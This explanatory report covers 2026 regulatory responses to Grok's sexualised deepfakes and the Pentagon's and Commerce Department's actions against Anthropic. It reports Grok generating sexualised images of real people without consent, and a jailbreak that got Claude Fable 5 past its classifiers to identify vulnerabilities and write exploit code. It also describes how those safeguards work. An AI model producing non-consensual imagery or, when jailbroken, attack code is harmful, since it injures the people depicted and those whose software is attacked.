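The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after five days. Its cybercrime agency said the company had promised that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reported that several agencies also carried out a technical assessment.

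Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives. The regulator said X had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia restored access "conditionally" in February after X committed in writing to concrete steps against misuse, and said it would suspend Grok again if it found violations, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis.

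The Singaporean research institute RSIS (2026) notes that all three governments said they would restore access once xAI complied with local law and improved its safeguards. This gave xAI a quick way to get the blocks lifted. It gave rivals less guidance, because the public descriptions of xAI's promises leave out which requests an image generator must refuse and how reliably it must refuse them. Italy's conditions for ChatGPT were much more specific.

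The blocks also don't fully explain the changes to Grok. X added restrictions beyond its paywall under pressure from European regulators, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. But the promise to the Philippines went further than X's general restriction because it covered all image manipulation.

### The authorities that investigated instead

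The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content before they change their service, take steps to keep the most serious kinds away from users, and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it (law firm Taylor Wessing, 2026). Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

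The procedure is deliberately slow. If Ofcom believes X broke the law, it must send the company a provisional decision with its evidence and consider the reply before making a final decision. In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now determine whether X had complied. It had not issued a provisional decision.

Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images, because the Act doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one exchange, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. But after discussions with Ofcom, the company blocked users from generating images of real people in revealing clothing, and later stopped people in the UK from using the app to view or make pornography. Ofcom thus used informal pressure, of the kind Wu defended, to get some of what the three Asian governments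 had sought with blocks. The safeguards may not have worked well, since Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The case examines whether X properly did so when it added Grok, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle argues that X did not. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

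Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December. The Commission had by then fined only two companies under the Act, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. One was X, but that fine came in December 2025, before the Grok investigation began. Vergnolle also describes intense US government pressure to weaken enforcement of the Act, which makes any decision against an American platform politically risky.

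California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation the same week as Ofcom. On 16 January he sent xAI a cease and desist letter, which is a demand to stop, not a court order. The letter cited state public decency laws and a deepfake pornography law that had taken effect two weeks earlier, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). In late November, Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* listed the Californian investigation but reported no outcome.

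By then the city of Baltimore had sued the company, and on 23 November Oregon and Virginia filed separate lawsuits under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that limiting the image tool to paying subscribers simply made the abuse "profitable". The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

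The blocks ended within weeks, but the investigations were still open many months later. The blocks settled very little about the law, since a promise to one ministry binds only the company that made it. A final decision by Ofcom or the Commission would show other platforms what they must do before they add an image generator.

### Whether Grok led to the EU ban

The EU added its ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Companies may not supply such systems in the EU, and nobody may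 use them there. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*).

The EU ban covers general-purpose systems such as Grok as well as "nudification" apps, which are made to undress people in photographs. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers can't put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against generating such images, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the standard for adequate safeguards isn't settled yet.

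Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* says the EU moved to outlaw these systems after the outrage over Grok. The dates fit, and so does the requirement for safeguards, since Grok is a general chatbot that carried out requests it should have refused. But Axadle cites no legislative document. The best evidence would be the drafts of the amending law. If the ban first appeared after January 2026, Grok very probably prompted or at least hastened it. If an earlier draft already contained the ban, Grok can at most have influenced its wording or helped it pass.

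Legislators elsewhere had noticed the problem before the scandal. California's deepfake pornography law took effect at the start of January, so the state must have passed it earlier. Nudification apps cause the same harm as Grok's images, and that harm could have led to a European ban without Grok, though perhaps not so soon.

Even if Grok did cause the ban, the blocks in Asia may not have contributed to it, since European legislators could see the images on X for themselves. The EU never blocked Grok and had no measure of its own to turn into a general rule. The ban would count as codification in the strict sense only if legislators had drawn on the Indonesian, Malaysian or Philippine decisions, and no evidence has emerged that they did.

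Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new prohibition. She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or closely connected to it, so the Digital Services Act already required X to deal with the risk. Her argument is good for X but weaker for a small company that sells a nudification app, because the risk duties she relies on apply only to very large platforms.

Dates also matter for the UK's plans to ban nudification tools. If the UK committed to a ban before January 2026, the policy did not begin with Grok, although the scandal could still have sped it up. The UK also places general duties on platforms. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures deal with images spreading on platforms, but the gap that protected the separate Grok app concerned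 the images a chatbot creates.

### Rival image generators

There is no sign that Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines went on to block a rival general-purpose chatbot for the same reason. One likely reason is that the rivals behaved differently. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that most major AI developers had designed their products so that users could not make sexualised images with them. If the allegation is right, governments had few comparable products to block, rivals had little to change in anticipation, and the EU ban mostly requires large developers to keep safeguards they already had.

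The next measures are more likely to target smaller nudification apps. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. These requests, made under the Digital Services Act, can lead to formal investigations but do not mean that any of the companies has broken the law.

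## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its Claude models in military work. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon issued two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. It won one case in August and lost the other in September, so one designation was still in force in November. The June export order was a separate measure under another law.

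### The two uses that Anthropic refused to permit

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounted the relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides dispute little of her account. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

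In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic defended both limits without assuming that the military would break the law. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more records than its staff could read, but a model could search and combine them all. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for uses where a mistake could be so grave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits were based on how the models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducted operations. He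 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon maintained that the government decides, within the law, how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier may veto those decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

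On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later.

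### What the designation barred contractors from doing

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems without the usual procedure for suspending or debarring a contractor. Hegseth used two versions of this power:

- *10 U.S.C. § 3252*, which grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 about the globalised technology industry, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".
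- *41 U.S.C. § 4713*, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" certain information technology, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The designation used existing powers, but it was an ad hoc measure because neither statute requires a supplier to permit every lawful use of its product.

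Hegseth's announcement went much further than either statute. He declared that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a firm that made boots for the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised such a ban.

The formal documents, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, were narrower. The § 3252 designation excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. Under § 4713, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude in work for unrelated customers.

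Neither designation had an end date. Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum he wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic learned of these reasons only after it sued, when the government filed its record on the public docket.

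### The California ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin granted a temporary injunction in the California case, which suspended the § 3252 designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth while the lawsuit was pending. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. A plaintiff normally has to show that it is likely to win before a court grants such an order. Lin's final judgment of 27 August upheld most of Anthropic's claims.

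For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's action. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private.

Lin disagreed. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and the private talks had stayed respectful. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

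She also relied on the timing of the measures, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hegseth had set the deadline before Amodei's statement and would presumably have acted when it expired. Michael's complaints about the press are stronger evidence, because he gave them as reasons for the designation.

Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government labelled it a security risk and barred it from contracts. The government had shown no urgency to justify skipping this step. A reply could have corrected the government's basic mistake of thinking that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Each new version also needs the Pentagon's testing and approval. By the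 time of the judgment, the government had dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

The Pentagon had also broken the rules for § 3252 designations. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, yet the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

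Lin held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims, that Trump had exceeded his powers as president. The court set aside the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and permanently barred the agencies it had ruled against from carrying out the measures.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

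The challenge to the § 4713 designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The § 4713 designation stayed in force while Lin's injunction suspended the other designation.

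On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon may treat that as a supply-chain risk.

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited tasks Claude had refused for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

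The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It rejected the procedural claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company that it was excluded and why, and given it a chance to object afterwards.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

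### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes partly explains why the courts ruled differently. One statute refers to "an adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company bargaining in the open, while the other refers to "any person", which certainly covers such a company. The wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, since both courts judged the same officials' motives in the same dispute.

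Lin and Katsas also saw the technical risk differently. Lin emphasised that the two military restrictions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, while Katsas emphasised that Anthropic could train restrictions into its models. One refusal in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the D.C. Circuit counted past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had resolved them.

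Katsas was right that training shapes what a model will do, and no customer can test every situation in advance. But this is true of every AI developer's models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin found that this left only the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic as grounds for the designation. If a lack of trust is enough, officials could designate any supplier they come to distrust.

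On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

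### What a win for Anthropic would leave open

Even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her order lets agencies end their contracts with the company by lawful means. The order protects only Anthropic. Another developer would have to bring its own case, and other judges would not have to follow Lin's reasoning. A ruling by the full D.C. Circuit would matter more, because challenges to § 4713 exclusions go directly to that court.

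How far such a ruling protected other companies would depend on its grounds:

- *The meaning of "manipulate".* If the court required a hostile motive, the Pentagon could not use § 4713 against another developer merely for insisting on open restrictions.
- *Retaliation.* A ruling on this ground would protect companies that criticise the government publicly. It would do little for one that refused the same terms in private, and officials could make retaliation harder to prove by keeping hostile remarks out of their documents.
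- *Lack of notice.* The Pentagon could warn the next company, consider its reply and reach the same decision. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had made procedural errors when it labelled the lidar maker Hesai a "Chinese military company", but it left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

A ruling on these grounds would not settle whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to drop its restrictions. Hegseth threatened to do so but never did, and neither court had to decide whether he could.

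### Whether other companies faced the same designation

There is no sign that the Pentagon has designated a second American AI company. In July, Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) called the § 3252 designation "unprecedented". In October, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Because they were reportedly warning about the risk to other companies, they would have had good reason to mention a second designation if they knew of one. This is only weak evidence against a second designation, since the Pentagon could have excluded a smaller supplier with little publicity.

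Many other agencies also acted against Anthropic, but they were carrying out Trump's order rather than copying the Pentagon's designation. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on the day of the order, and the Treasury and the State Department also moved to stop using Claude.

The September ruling makes a second designation easier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use § 4713 against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. But the Pentagon may have little reason to do so if its other suppliers accept its terms.

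### Whether the demand reached other suppliers

The demand behind the designation applied to all of the Pentagon's AI suppliers from the start. On 9 January, seven weeks before he announced the designation, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The designation therefore did not lead to the policy, but it showed suppliers what could happen to them if they refused the provision.

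It is hard to tell whether the designation changed what other developers accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If that was true, those vendors had no objections for the designation to overcome. But he said this to pressure Anthropic, and a vendor that had not objected yet might have objected after seeing a draft contract.

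OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" reportedly included in that agreement as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so he may have been biased. If the safety layer did limit what the military could do, the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI something close to what it punished Anthropic for requesting, which would support Lin's view of its motives. If it did not, OpenAI had in substance met the Pentagon's demand.

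The clearest early reactions came from customers. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process.

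The designation could also have led rival developers to comply with the Pentagon's wishes before being asked. The former officials argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. A developer that feared designation could leave a restriction out of its first draft, and there would be no public dispute to show that it had considered one.

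## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered that foreign nationals could not have access to either model without a licence. The order was an ad hoc measure, because no general rule required a licence to give people access to an AI model.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

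Within three days the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm or deny this, but he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global.

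The best-known account of what happened next comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises him as saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) likewise reports that the administration complained that the company did not respond seriously.

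Anthropic did not mention such a request in its public statements of 12 and 30 June. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked for a fix without handing over the report. Either way, Anthropic had very little time, because the exchange took place between a Tuesday launch and a Friday afternoon. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked the department whether and when it had requested a voluntary pause, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

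The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter like those BIS had sent to Nvidia and AMD, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this one himself and addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick wrote that the company must apply for a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. He cited the laws he was using but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

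The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. A US official confirmed on 13 June that the department had sent it (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)), and Bloomberg published the text three days later. Until then, outsiders had to infer the terms from Anthropic's description.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter required a licence to export the models to any destination or release them to a "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. Under the export regulations, an individual is a foreign person if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

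Blocking internet traffic from other countries would have satisfied only part of the order. A Canadian student in Boston and her American roommate connect from the same place, and their questions to Fable 5 would not show which of them needed a licence. For a business account, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship and residence status of every employee who used it. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Across hundreds of millions of users, even a very accurate check would have let many foreign nationals through, and each mistake could have exposed the company to penalties.

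Anthropic was formally allowed to apply for licences. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the procedure, which uses the same online portal as other export applications. But the letter required individually validated licences, which suit a known shipment to a known buyer much better than a service that anyone can join in a few minutes.

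The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Rozenshtein points out that such a restriction could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic's older models remained available to everyone.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort. Kessler told the House committee that the government based the order on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

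Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one specific thing it should refuse, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The company considered perfect resistance to jailbreaks impossible at present, so it had combined several safeguards with monitoring to catch people who got past them.

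Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The Kimi result is particularly awkward for the government, because an export control can't keep a Chinese military agency from using a Chinese model.

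These tests have limits. Anthropic ran them itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and it did not explain how much guidance it gave the other models. A model can often find a flaw it would otherwise miss if someone points it to the right part of the program.

The comparison also doesn't fully answer the officials' concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. A gap in those safeguards could therefore matter more than a similar gap in GPT-5.5's, even if the first person to use it found only minor flaws. Anthropic said the technique did not give access to any abilities unique to Mythos, but officials may have worried that somebody would find another technique that did.

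The two sides could describe the same finding so differently partly because of how Anthropic's safeguards work. Fable 5 relies partly on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well, because this "safety margin" makes a dangerous request less likely to get through. A user can therefore bypass a classifier and get only routine help with defending software. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in this category. An official who saw the same result would see a model doing something its maker had said it would refuse to do.

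More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to HEAL Security. At least one security researcher who had seen Amazon's work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak", as Hoefer notes. But few of the signatories had probably seen the evidence, and many people in the field had a practical interest in getting the models back.

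Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. If the report is right, it would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 at all. Anthropic supplied that model to its partners for hacking work, so nobody needed a jailbreak to get such help from it.

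### Had the same department already cleared the launch?

Anthropic said that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch, its staff worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, together spending thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main evaluator of frontier models, is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS.

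Agencies in the department had not necessarily cleared the launch, however. CAISI evaluates models under agreements with their developers, but testing a model does not imply approval of its release. Anthropic did not claim that CAISI or anyone else in government had approved Fable 5.

CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is a harder problem for the government. When the committee asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account, written on the day the controls ended, and CAISI may have formed that view only after the order. CAISI could also have thought the safeguards very strong but still too weak for a model this capable. The order came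 with no assessment showing whether CAISI had recommended it.

### How Anthropic got the controls lifted

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. US officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick in person, while Amodei stayed mostly out of the negotiations, which helped reduce the friction.

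Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the safeguard the government obtained made Fable 5 less useful and hardly any safer.

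On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. He wrote in a letter to Brown that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so nobody had to check individual users' nationality at approved organisations. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Mayer Brown.

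The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. So for four days approved organisations could use the more dangerous version of the model while the safer one remained unavailable. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, because the list gave them direct control over access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 had been open to anyone and protected only by its safeguards.

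Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. He told Brown that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, including deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter recorded two undertakings by Anthropic:

- It would look for security risks in the models and address them. DW, citing Reuters, gives the promise as to "detect" such risks, while Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, quote the word as "deter".
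- It would work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

Neither undertaking sets a level of safety that a rival could measure its own model against. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed commitments. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give the government expanded access to the models and their safeguards before release, and assign technical staff to help test them. It would also report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier, so not all of it resulted from the order.

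Anthropic also began drafting an industry standard for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal gives each jailbreak a score on four questions:

- How much does it let an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
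- How easily can somebody find out about it?

Such a scale would give officials a common measure of when to intervene, which they lacked in June. But the scale isn't neutral, because its low score for anything weaker models can already do reflects Anthropic's main argument against the June order.

### Does using a hosted model count as exporting it?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with certain countries' military intelligence services. Both powers cover exports and similar transfers, so the order was lawful only if Anthropic exports or transfers something when it lets a foreign national use a model on its servers.

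The order also covered deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, a company that shows a restricted chip design to an Indian engineer in Texas may need a licence to export it to India.

An Anthropic customer is in a different position from the engineer. The customer types a question, the model processes it on a server, and an answer comes back. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control in this exchange:

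- *The model's weights.* These are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. They are the clearest example of "technology", but they never leave the developer's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on weights would affect foreign employees who handle them and leave ordinary users alone.
- *The model's answers.* The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps somebody build a restricted hacking tool could arguably qualify.
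- *Access to the running model.* The government has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export.

Rozenshtein concluded that the order had "at least a facially plausible legal framework", unlike the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which he considered legally dubious. But he thought Commerce could justify cutting off all foreign users only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters would fail to stop dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters would fail. He was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer which powers Lutnick had used.

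With the text available, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, was more sceptical. Its main objection concerns the word "release". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. Fable 5's users never see its weights, design or source code. If nothing has been released, the deemed-export rule gives Commerce no power over foreign users in the United States.

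According to the essay, the theory about answers probably cannot justify the order either. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers might help someone develop. The order also applied before the model produced the answers, which looks like another attempt to control potential access.

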